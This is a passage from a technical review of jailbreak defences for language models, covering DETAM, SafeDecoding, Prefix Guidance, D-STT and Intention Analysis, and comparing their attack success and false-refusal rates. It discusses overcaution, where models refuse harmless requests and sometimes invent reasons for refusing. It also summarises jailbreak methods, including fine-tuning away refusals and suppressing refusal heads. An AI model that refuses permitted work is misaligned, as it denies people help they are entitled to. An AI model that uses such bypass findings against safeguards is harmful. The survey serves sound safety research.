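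A language model picks out the words in each new prompt that express the core request. DETAM then multiplies their attention weights in the selected heads by 5 and rescales all the weights to sum to one. Words that had 10% of a head's attention would then have 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. (The paper's text describes this increase in the weights, but its printed formula multiplies the attention mask, which would change nothing under the usual convention that the mask is zero wherever attention is allowed.) DETAM changes the weights only for the first few tokens of the response, because refusals typically begin there.

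On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, DETAM cut the average success rate of five attacks from 31.8% to 0.8% for Llama 2 and from 61.6% to 2.2% for Vicuna-13B. In a separate test on Llama 3, one attack succeeded 96% of the time without a defence, 22% with randomly chosen attention heads and 4% with the selected ones. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from increasing attention to the request, and almost any heads would provide it.

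DETAM raised the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama 2 refused from 32.0% to 66.4%. XSTest is full of harmless requests with alarming words, so a method that increases attention to such words would be expected to do badly there. On another set of difficult harmless requests, the false-refusal rate fell from 92.3% to 85.7%, but it had little room to rise because the model already refused nearly all of them.

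### Spreading attention or focusing it

Li and colleagues explain jailbreaks in nearly the opposite way to Wu and colleagues. They argue that training a model to be helpful teaches it to spread attention over the whole prompt, whereas safety requires it to focus on the harmful words and ignore the rest. To test this, they ran the same jailbreaks with two short system prompts, one calling the model helpful and the other calling it safe. In the five most sensitive heads, the harmful request got less attention under the "helpful" prompt. A single word about safety can therefore change attention, which is another reason to suspect that POSD's safety instructions produce some of the effect its designers attribute to the definitions.

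| | POSD | Attention Sharpening | DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where attention should change | The model's output | The prompt | The words that state the request |
| Intended change | More even | More concentrated | More weight on those words |
| Heads affected | Not specified | All | Selected ones |
| When it should matter | Throughout a long response | At every token | At the first few tokens |

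Focusing attention on harmful words conflicts with spreading it evenly if the even spread has to cover the whole context. Even attention over 550 tokens would leave two harmful words with 0.4% of the total between them. But attention can be focused within the prompt and still be spread evenly across the output. A model could give 30% of its attention to the two harmful words, 10% to the rest of the prompt, and divide the remaining 60% equally among 500 output tokens. Different attention heads could also produce the two patterns. The focus could come first, while the model decides whether to refuse, and the even spread could become important only later.

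Definitions complicate this further because they put the harmful words into the output, so attention to the output can also be attention to the harm. In the example above, 40 tokens of definitions would get 0.6 × 40/500, or about 5% of the total attention. That is far more than if attention went almost entirely to recent tokens, but much less than if the model focused on the definitions. Spreading attention evenly is therefore at best an indirect way to achieve what POSD needs. The combined weight on the harmful words, wherever they appear, would be a better measure.

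Even that measure might not predict refusals, because a model may still comply when its attention is spread out and partly on the harmful request. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that contribute most to a successful jailbreak attend to the system prompt, the user's request and the jailbreak text all at once.

### From attention to refusal

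An attention weight measures how much a head takes from a token, but the effect also depends on what the head takes. Researchers can compare a head's output with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal numbers for harmful and harmless prompts. If r is that direction and vⱼ is the value list of token j, the token's contribution to refusal is

αᵢⱼ × (vⱼ · r)

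Suppose a harmful request gets 0.3 of a head's attention and has a value of +2 along r, so it contributes +0.6. The head's total is +0.6 if the other 0.7 goes to neutral text with a value of 0, but −0.1 if it goes to jailbreak text with a value of −1. The request gets the same attention in both cases, but in the second the head no longer pushes towards refusal.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) report something like this in real models. They compared plain harmful requests that Llama 2 and Llama 3 refused with jailbroken versions that succeeded. They found one group of attention heads, mostly in the early layers, that stops supporting refusal under a jailbreak, and another in the middle layers that continues to signal harm even when the model complies. The tokens of the original request contributed about equally to both groups. The jailbreak text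 made the difference, pushing the first group strongly away from refusal and the second strongly towards it. Reduced attention to the request is therefore not the main difference between the groups, though it may still play a part.

To test causation, Yin and colleagues weakened the refusal signal in eight heads of the first group while the models read plain harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from about zero to 95.0% for Llama 3 and 81.6% for Llama 2, compared with only 4.0% and 10.2% when they did the same to about 20 random heads. This shows that suppressing these heads can be enough to prevent refusal, but real jailbreaks may also work in other ways. The experiment also changed the heads' output rather than where they attended. The sample of jailbreaks was small. Out of about 10,000 attempts, only 176 jailbreaks of Llama 3 and 378 of Llama 2 met the criteria.

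These results cast doubt on measuring Defense Threshold Decay at the last layer. In Llama 3, the two groups lie within the first 13 of 32 layers, although Yin and colleagues did not examine later ones. Averaging over heads is also a problem. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) found that only a few heads had much influence on jailbreaks. Attack success rose when the researchers disabled some of these heads and fell when they disabled others. An average could stay the same while two such heads changed in opposite ways.

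A head that seems related to safety is also not necessarily essential. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), switching off up to 20 apparent safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models. This need not contradict the experiment with eight heads, in which Yin and colleagues pushed the heads' contributions against refusal. Switching off a head only removes its contribution, and other heads may compensate for the loss.

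### Harm that a model detects but does not act on

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers contain. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the numbers at the last token of the prompt, just before the response begins. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests in each of three models. When jailbreak text surrounded the same requests, detection fell to 72.2% for Llama 3.1, 86.9% for Mistral and 63.6% for OLMo 3.

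The probes missed 696 jailbreaks across the three models, and in 279 of these Doda could locate the original request inside the prompt. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request and a low one at the last token. On its own, this is weak evidence that the model had recognised the harm, because the same probes also gave a high score somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt. A method that followed how the internal numbers changed across the prompt did better, detecting at least 97% of the jailbreaks in each model and wrongly flagging 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. The information was evidently present in the sequence, even when the probe did not detect it at the last token.

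This is a more plausible way for definitions to help than keeping attention evenly spread. To define "forge", a model has to go back to that word in the prompt and write its meaning just before the answer. Information about harm that was missing at the end of the prompt might then be available when the model decides what to do. Doda did not test definitions or measure attention, so this remains a guess.

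Attention is only part of how a model turns information about harm into a refusal. Each transformer layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a smaller network that processes each token's numbers separately after attention has combined information from different tokens. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions and refuse. Probes could already recognise harmful prompts before that training, and did so more easily from the output of attention than from that of the MLPs. In all 18 models, the training strengthened the MLPs' tendency to raise the scores of refusal words for harmful prompts, especially in the last quarter of the layers. It did not consistently improve recognition.

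Weng and colleagues then inserted attention outputs from harmful prompts while a model was processing harmless ones. This raised the number of harmless prompts that Gemma 4 12B refused from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs, the number fell to 16. Attention can therefore cause a refusal, but largely through the later MLPs that process its output. The effect varied between models, and Qwen 3.5 9B refused 29 prompts both before and after the insertion.

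Jailbreaks can interfere at either stage. Some that Weng and colleagues studied weakened the recognition of harm, which fits Attention Slipping. Others left more of that recognition intact, but the push towards refusal was weak. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) also lists both kinds of explanation in its review of earlier work. Attention and MLPs probably don't divide the two stages cleanly between them, since *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies some attention heads that detect harm and others that help to write the refusal.

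The two signals are more useful together. Weng and colleagues built a system that measures both signals before the first token of the response and uses them to determine whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. They tested it on eight models, using jailbreaks that had mostly succeeded and harmless requests that the models had mostly refused.

| Signal used to choose the reminder | Jailbreak success | False refusals |
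|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 95.97% | 88.73% |
| Attention only | 39.94% | 74.32% |
| MLP only | 37.15% | 67.47% |
| Both | 35.17% | 55.72% |

Some newer defences also change what attention heads contribute without altering the attention weights. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), for example, learns which heads to adjust and scales their outputs up or down depending on the request.

Testing POSD's own explanation would require an open model and a set of harmful prompts. Researchers could generate responses of equal length with and without POSD and record, in every layer, how much attention goes to the harmful words in the prompt and to their definitions in the output. They could then stop the rest of the response from attending to the definitions. If the model still refused as often, POSD's effect would probably come from the instructions in its system prompt.

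## Starting the response with a refusal

POSD is meant to use definitions to lead a model into a refusal it has already learned to write. Other defences skip the definitions and supply the start of the refusal. The argument for doing this is based largely on a 2024 finding about how safety training changes a model.

### What safety training changes

Qi and colleagues tested two base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training, on the 330 harmful HEx-PHI instructions. They prefilled each response with the start of a refusal, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the response was harmful.

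| Prefilled opening | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With nothing prefilled, the safety-trained versions of these models gave harmful responses to 0% and 2.1% of the instructions. Prefilling five words was therefore enough to make a model without safety training look about as safe as one with it. "I apologize" alone worked less well, probably because an apology can lead to many things besides a refusal.

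The experiment implies that a model could score well on such tests even if safety training only made a few refusal words likely at the start of its responses. It doesn't show that base models recognise harm, because every instruction was harmful and a base model might continue a refusal just as readily after a harmless request.

Qi and colleagues tested whether training takes this shortcut by comparing trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found shallow safety alignment in both model families. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The divergence between the trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at the first token to about 0.5 by around the twentieth. By then the harmful answer is under way,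 and the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

Some of this fall may have nothing to do with safety. Later tokens are easier to predict because they have more text before them, so any two models will tend to agree on them. A second experiment by Qi and colleagues is harder to explain that way. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and after only six updates to its parameters, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, which suggests that much of its safety had depended on those tokens.

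### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues attribute this to training, which never gives the model a reason to learn more. People write the example refusals for instruction tuning, and they don't naturally write responses that begin to help with a crime and then refuse. Later training bases rewards on the model's own responses. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one.

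This is puzzling, because a refusal can be hundreds of tokens long and instruction tuning trains the model on all of them. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the later tokens teach the model very little. Language models tend to continue whatever they have begun, which Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency. In their formal definition, for any small number ε there is a position in the response after which the base model always gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε.

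The effect on training follows from the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In instruction tuning, the loss for a token to which the model gives probability p is −ln(p), and its slope with respect to the token's score is

d(−ln p)/ds = −(1 − p)

so the push that raises the score has strength 1 − p. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 as the first word of its response to a harmful request. The push is 0.98. If the response already reads "I cannot fulfill your" and the model gives "request" a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for both instruction tuning and a common form of preference alignment. Under their assumption, the sensitivity of late predictions to changes in the parameters is below C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the parameters affect the scores. Late predictions therefore stay close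 to the base model's over many training steps, provided that the steps are small.

Real probabilities are much lower than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues measured them for two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to what they describe as around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the bound is C, which would hold for any model. They present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption, since people can say the same thing in many ways in ordinary language.

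The argument holds even without high probabilities, as long as the base model continues refusals roughly as the training examples do, which the prefilling experiment makes plausible. Averaged over many examples, the push on a word's score is the share of examples in which that word comes next minus the probability the model already gives it. If half the training refusals continue with "request" and the model already gives "request" a probability of 0.5, the pushes cancel out.

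Bach and colleagues propose another reason. An early token is part of the context for every later one, so the parameters that affect it receive training signals from many parts of the loss, whereas those that affect a late token receive them mainly from that token's own loss. They define a measure of signal strength at each position but report no values for it in the main text. Their evidence is a count of base-favoured tokens, which are more probable under the base model than under the trained model. For harmful requests with a compliant opening, they found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onwards. For ordinary requests, the figures were 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting, not harmful words.

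These counts are hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities sum to one, so two models that differ at all must have some base-favoured tokens. Bach and colleagues also attribute the early base-favoured tokens to conflict during training and the later ones to a lack of training, so neither a high nor a low count would contradict their explanation. They compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so the counts also reflect differences between the two releases. Lyu and colleagues' account is simpler and has better support, although both accounts could be partly right.

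The divergence also does not have to be concentrated on the first tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026), which trains a model to assess a request before replying, reports that the divergence spreads across the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision.

### SafeDecoding

Xu and colleagues released SafeDecoding a few months before Qi and colleagues described shallow safety alignment. Xu's team borrowed from attackers the idea of influencing how a response begins.

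The method needs a second copy of the model, called the expert. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, had the original model respond twice to each, and kept the responses that GPT-4 classified as refusals. They then trained the expert on these examples (at most 72), which took less than a minute.

When a request arrives, both models calculate probabilities for the next token. The software lists each model's most probable tokens and extends the two lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Each shared token v then gets the value

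P(v) = p(v) + α × (p′(v) − p(v))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the defence. Xu and colleagues set α to 3. The software rescales the values, chooses a token, does the same for the second token, and leaves the rest of the response to the original model.

Some invented probabilities show what the formula does.

| Request | Token | Original model | Expert | Value with α = 3 |
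|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Harmful | "I" | 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.00 |
| Harmless | "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Harmless | "I" | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

A probability can't be negative, but only the order matters if the software picks the token with the highest value. For the harmful request, "I" has the highest value by a wide margin, as intended. "I" also has the highest value for the harmless request, although both models give "Sure" a higher probability. With α above 1, the formula goes beyond the expert's probabilities and exaggerates whatever its training changed. The expert was trained only on refusals, so refusal words may become more likely even for harmless requests. However, "I" can also begin a helpful answer.

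Xu and colleagues tested six attacks on five models. These are the averages of their published rates:

| Model | Attack success without SafeDecoding | Attack success with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| Guanaco | 84.5% | 9.3% |
| Falcon | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Dolphin | 92.3% | 56.2% |

Dolphin is an "uncensored" model that rarely refuses, so Xu and colleagues had to rewrite its system prompt to obtain refusals for training the expert. SafeDecoding's poor result on Dolphin fits the idea that the method mostly brings out refusals a model has already learned.

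The expert model was less useful as a classifier of harmful requests. When Xu and colleagues asked it whether requests to Vicuna were harmful, four attacks still succeeded 8% to 98% of the time, compared with 0% to 4% under SafeDecoding. Llama 2 often responded to the request instead of the question.

These success rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two measures usually agree. But one attack's success rate on Guanaco fell from 100% to 2% while its average harm rating fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, so some responses evidently contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%, the model first refused and then complied. They call such cases rare, which seems to understate how often they occurred.

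In tests, SafeDecoding had little effect on ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to varied tasks from 1 to 10, it lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The Vicuna expert on its own scored only 3.46, because it refused many harmless prompts. SafeDecoding keeps most of the original model's helpfulness by limiting the expert's influence to two tokens and allowing only tokens that are also likely under the original model. Generation took 7% longer per token for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama 2. The paper reports no false-refusal rate.

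### Prefix Guidance

A refusal opening can also be used to test whether a request is harmful. *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) forces the model to begin with a refusal and then examines the reason that follows. The reason is usually that the request is illegal or unethical if the request is harmful, whereas the reason for refusing a harmless request is made up. For example, when a user asked Vicuna to name three topics related to fitness, the forced refusal continued with the claim that the user's list was incomplete.

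The defence works in three steps:

1. The software prefills a refusal opening and the model adds 50 tokens.
2. A classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa with extra training, reads the result and decides whether the model is refusing because of harm.
3. If so, the model finishes the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the text, and the model answers the original request from the beginning.

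To train the classifier, Zhao and colleagues generated refusals from Vicuna for 1,550 harmful and 1,550 ordinary instructions. To choose the opening for each model, they took the longest opening its refusals shared, cut it to various lengths, and kept the version that produced the fewest reasons of the wrong kind on sample requests. The chosen opening was "I'm sorry, but I cannot" for Vicuna and "I" for Llama 2.

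Prefix Guidance cut the average success rate of five attacks from 94.4% to 12.8% for Vicuna, from 8.8% to 0.8% for Llama 2 and from 89.6% to 16% for Guanaco. SafeDecoding reached 20% for Vicuna and 0.8% for Llama 2 on the same attacks. The difference for Vicuna came almost entirely from an attack that rewrites the request and hides it in another task, such as completing a story. That attack succeeded 92% of the time against SafeDecoding and 54% against Prefix Guidance. SafeDecoding has little effect if the attack also works on the expert model, because the two models' probabilities then hardly differ. Prefix Guidance makes the model start with a refusal and then generate 50 tokens explaining what is wrong.

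Prefix Guidance should cost harmless users only time, provided that the classifier is right, since they get the ordinary answer in the end. Any loss of quality should therefore come from false refusals, apart from random variation. Zhao and colleagues did not count false refusals, but their other results allow a rough estimate. They used the first 800 instructions of Just-Eval, for which a GPT model rates answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Vicuna's helpfulness fell from 4.36 to 4.10. If every false refusal scored 1 and the other answers stayed the same, the share of false refusals would be

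(4.36 − 4.10) / (4.36 − 1) = 0.077

or about 8%. It would be higher if some refusals scored more than 1. Llama 2's helpfulness hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues list the delay as a limitation. If the model discards 50 tokens before a 300-token answer, it generates a sixth more text, and the user sees nothing until the classifier has decided. The added delay is shorter for a harmful request because the 50 tokens become part of the final refusal.

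### D-STT, a single forced token

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *One Trigger Token Is Enough*, reduce the intervention to one token. Their defence, D-STT, needs neither an expert nor a classifier. They collect 72 refusals from the model, in the same way as Xu and colleagues, and count how often each token comes first:

P(v) = (number of refusals that begin with v) / 72

The software draws the first token of every response from these frequencies, and the model writes the rest normally. All the Llama 2 refusals that Gu and colleagues examined began with "I", so the defence starts every Llama 2 response with "I".

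Gu and colleagues arrived at this design after applying four existing defences to Llama 2, including SafeDecoding and Self-Reminder. At least 97.9% of the refusals began with the token "I", as the model's ordinary refusals do. They conclude that these defences succeed by producing the "safety trigger tokens" that lead to a refusal. However, the comparison covered only refusals, so it mostly shows that refusals begin alike.

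In a control experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the trigger token with "Hi", which suits a refusal and an answer equally well. For one attack on Vicuna, "Hi" reduced the success rate from 88% to 46%, and the trigger token reduced it to 6%. About half the benefit therefore came from preventing the opening that the attacker wanted, and the rest depended on the trigger token itself. For Llama 2, "Hi" left the success rate at 18%, while the trigger token reduced it to zero.

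Gu and colleagues ran eight attacks on five models and tested the earlier defences alongside their own. Each rate below is an average over the eight attacks, with 50 prompts per attack.

| Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding | Prefix Guidance | D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 78.5% | 60.8% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 8.0% |
| Llama 2 | 11.0% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 32.3% | 29.3% | 33.0% | 15.0% |
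| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 27.5% | failed | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 13.0% | failed | 17.5% | 16.5% |

Of the three refusal-based defences, D-STT had the lowest rate of successful attacks on four of the five models. But all three removed a smaller share of successful attacks from the three newer models than from Vicuna. SafeDecoding failed completely on two of the newer models because they often ended their responses immediately. On Llama 3.1, the plain safety reminder did at least as well as D-STT. Its rate of successful attacks was 3.5 percentage points lower, which could be chance, but its average harm rating was also lower, at 1.30 compared with 1.69. Gu and colleagues suggest that newer models benefit more from a reminder because they understand instructions better. If they are right, forcing the opening may have helped most with models that could not reliably follow a written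 safety instruction. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results provide little direct evidence about the models of 2026.

### The cost to ordinary users

Forcing a response to open with a refusal commits the model to turning down even a harmless request. If the model then invents a reason, such as the user's list being incomplete, the user may also waste time correcting a list that was already complete. Opening with an explanation should do less damage, because a definition is true whether or not the request is harmful, and the model can still help or refuse after giving it.

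The data support the first half of this argument well. Gu and colleagues compared the average Just-Eval scores of longer and shorter versions of D-STT on Llama 2.

| Forced tokens | Loss in average Just-Eval score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 23.5% |

The average harm rating was the same with two forced tokens as with one, and about 3% better with four. Llama 2 was already hard to jailbreak, so there was little room for improvement. Forcing one token barely reduces helpfulness because the model can still answer the question. When a user asked Llama 2 how to wrap a present neatly, D-STT forced the first token and the model continued with "I'm glad you asked!" followed by instructions. Forcing a second token such as "cannot" would have prevented that answer.

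Quality scores for the three defences depend heavily on who did the testing. The next table shows the change in average Just-Eval score relative to the undefended model.

| Defence | Tested by | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | Xu and colleagues | −1.1% | −2.8% |
| SafeDecoding | Zhao and colleagues | −5.2% | −6.4% |
| SafeDecoding | Gu and colleagues | −9.2% | −13.4% |
| Prefix Guidance | Zhao and colleagues | −4.2% | +1.2% |
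| Prefix Guidance | Gu and colleagues | −19.8% | −8.0% |
| D-STT | Gu and colleagues | −2.8% | −1.5% |

SafeDecoding and Prefix Guidance both did better in their designers' tests than in those of later rivals. Differences in judges and settings could explain this without deliberate bias, but the table's only tests of D-STT are its designers' own. Using the helpfulness scores from Gu and colleagues raises the earlier estimate of Prefix Guidance's false refusals on Vicuna from about 8% to 33%. A fourth group, also promoting a rival method, found smaller losses for SafeDecoding. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports a fall of about 1% on Just-Eval for each of two models. On arithmetic problems, one model's score rose by 7% and the other's fell by 13%.

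Tests with ordinary requests also miss the users most likely to be wrongly refused, those whose harmless questions sound dangerous. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows this for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Self-Reminder kept refusals below 1% on science, mathematics and programming tasks, but raised them by 8.34 percentage points on XSTest, which measures refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The safety reminder that did so well on Llama 3.1 may therefore also increase refusals of such questions.

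Of the papers that introduced the three defences, only the one by Gu and colleagues reports false refusals on XSTest. D-STT raised the rate slightly for four models: from 41.2% to 42.4% for Llama 2, from 34% to 36% for Vicuna, from 2% to 4% for Qwen 2.5 and from 9.2% to 11.6% for Llama 3.1. For Gemma 2 it rose from 12% to 20.8%, or from 30 to 52 refusals in 250 requests. Gu and colleagues call the rates comparable, but the rise for Gemma 2 is too large to attribute to chance. Even one forced token can cause many more false refusals in a model that strongly associates it with refusing. Later designers have begun to treat false refusals as a central measure. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026), which also presets the first tokens, measures how often it blocks harmless requests.

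The other half of the argument, that explanatory openings do less harm, is still mostly theoretical for these defences. None of the three papers compares a refusal opening with an explanatory one, and the POSD paper does not measure false refusals. Definitions may still make false refusals more likely by drawing the model's attention to alarming words, as DETAM's results for Llama 2 suggest.

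## Stating the user's intent before answering

A model can also begin by stating what the user seems to want. Like POSD's definitions, this doesn't commit the model to answering or refusing, but the statement has to account for the whole request, so in principle it can distinguish the victim of a bicycle theft from the thief. The best-known defence of this kind is Intention Analysis, which Zhang, Ding and colleagues proposed in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024). They argue that jailbreaks typically hide a harmful question in a role-play or another elaborate scenario, and that the model focuses on the scenario so much that it overlooks the question. Models already refuse most harmful questions asked plainly, so a model that restates the hidden question in plain words should refuse it too.

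### One turn for the intent, another for the answer

In the first turn, software puts an instruction in front of the user's message. The model must identify the message's essential intention, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and must not answer it yet. Its reply has to begin "The essential intention of the query is". In the second turn, another instruction tells the model to answer the request with that intention in mind and to keep strictly to its own safety rules. If M is the model, P the system prompt, U the user's message, and A and B the two instructions, the outputs are

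R₁ = M(P, A + U)

R₂ = M(P, A + U, R₁, B)

where A + U is the instruction and the message joined into one text. The final answer is R₂. The stated intention isn't literally among its opening tokens, but the model writes R₂ with R₁ already in the context, so the effect should be similar. The software only asks for the opening words and doesn't prefill them. Llama 2 often ignored the request and refused straight away in the first turn.

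One test prompt tells the model to play a con artist and write a message recruiting helpers for a fake animal charity, with euphemisms in place of words such as "fraud". Without a defence, Vicuna-7B wrote the message. With Intention Analysis, it stated in the first turn that the intention was to generate text that "promotes fraudulent activities aimed at deceiving people for financial gain". It then refused and offered to help promote a real charity, although the first instruction did not require a refusal. It refused again in the second turn.

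This example makes the task look easier than it is, because the test prompt ends with a sentence describing its goal, which Vicuna copied almost word for word. ChatGLM-6B, another small model, did worse with a prompt about demolishing a neighbourhood and evicting the residents "by any means necessary". It described the user's intention as getting guidance on the demolition that would also ensure the residents' safety and well-being, but in the second turn it advised against the project.

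### The results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested five models against five attacks and three other models against four. They measured general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares the tested model's answers to 805 ordinary instructions with those of an older model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Self-Reminder | Attack success, Intention Analysis | Win rate, no defence | Win rate, Intention Analysis |
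|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.0% | 2.85% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 49.8% | 1.11% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 21.9% | 2.92% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| MPT-30B | 70.0% | 51.3% | 8.34% | 72.1% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 5.40% | 3.73% | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 1.03% | 0.03% | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 0.13% | 0.06% | 78.8% | 69.6% |
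| GPT-3.5 | 3.96% | 0.78% | 0.16% | 80.3% | 76.6% |

For most of the attacks, Zhang and colleagues searched the responses for stock refusal phrases. Their list includes "illegal" and "unethical", which an instruction about ethics and legality makes more likely to appear, so some of the attack success rates may be too low. But they used GPT-3.5 as the judge for one large set of role-play jailbreaks, and the defence also cut the success rate there, from 48.4% to 3.42% on Vicuna-7B. In a check of 200 defended responses, GPT-3.5's verdicts matched those of human experts 99% of the time.

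Intention Analysis did far better than a safety reminder on Vicuna and MPT, which had little safety training. On Llama 3 the two were practically equal. Both reduced the success rates of four of the five attacks to zero, and on the fifth the published rates match one harmful answer in 320 for Intention Analysis and two in 320 for the reminder. Both of Intention Analysis's instructions also contain safety reminders, so the difference between its results and those of the reminder alone is the best available estimate of what the rest of the procedure adds.

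Helpfulness fell most for two of the strongest models. Llama 3's AlpacaEval win rate dropped by 9.2 percentage points and DeepSeek-67B's by 7.8, each about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness. This fits the MMLU scores, which fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and the scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which rose slightly. But both are multiple-choice tests, and AlpacaEval is closer to what users ask for. Zhang and colleagues did not measure false refusals.

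The extra turn also raised the average time per prompt, from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds for Vicuna-7B, from 7.4 to 10.6 for Llama 3 and from 168 to 198 for DeepSeek-67B. These were jailbreak prompts, on which the defended model often saves time by writing a short refusal instead of a long harmful answer. It would not save this time on harmless requests.

### Does the stated intention matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong stated intention by replacing it with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens before the second turn. Attack success rose as they replaced more of the intentions, but stayed below 10% even when they replaced all of them. They attribute the low rate to the format of the exchange, and compare the result with research in which models learned almost as well from examples with random labels as from correctly labelled ones.

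The safety instructions are a simpler explanation, because they were present in both turns. Either way, most of the protection in this test didn't depend on the content of the stated intention. The test also leaves out the most worrying error, a plausible and innocent intention such as "to write a crime story", which, unlike random tokens, might give the model a reason to comply. ChatGLM's answer about the demolition shows that a model can recover from such a mistake, but it is a single case.

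Zhang and colleagues report that several models recognised the intention nearly 100% of the time, but they counted any first turn that began with the required words as a success. They say that models which began this way went on to identify the intention correctly, but they give no separate count. A model can evidently state an intention and still help with it, since the share of harmful final answers on one set of jailbreaks ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to about 19% for MPT-30B among the models with near-perfect recognition.

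A cheaper version puts everything into one turn. Its prompt asks the model to identify the intention and consider whether it breaks any guidelines, but adds that the model need not explain the intention. The model may therefore write nothing about it, which makes this version more like a long safety reminder. On the same set of jailbreaks, the results were:

| Model | No defence | One turn | Two turns |
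|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4% | 5.50% | 0.31% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4% | 1.13% | 1.12% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8% | 39.0% | 6.12% |

The one-turn version took an average of 12.6 seconds per prompt, slightly less than with no defence, while the two-turn version took 19.5 seconds. Writing the intention down in a separate turn made a great difference to ChatGLM but none to Vicuna-13B. Weaker models may need the extra step because they can't carry out several instructions at once.

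Zhang and colleagues also measured attention in Vicuna-13B, taking the highest attention score for each part of the prompt and averaging it over many jailbreaks. Intention Analysis reduced attention to the jailbreak text in every layer and increased attention to the user's intent. They conclude that the defence works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak. This explanation is closer to the idea behind DETAM, which shifts attention towards the request, than to the even spread of attention proposed in the POSD paper. But the defence also lengthens the prompt, and almost any added text could dilute attention to the jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their instructions with neutral text of the same length.

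### Later tests of the prompted method

Later researchers confirmed that Intention Analysis blocks many fixed jailbreaks but also found more weaknesses. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4.1-mini with the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Intention Analysis reduced the success rate of a fixed attack that nests the request in layers of fiction from between 49% and 86% to zero on all three models. An attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt still succeeded 32% of the time on Llama, 89% on Qwen and 60% on GPT-4.1-mini. These rates are conservative because Yeo and colleagues counted only responses with the maximum harm rating of 10.

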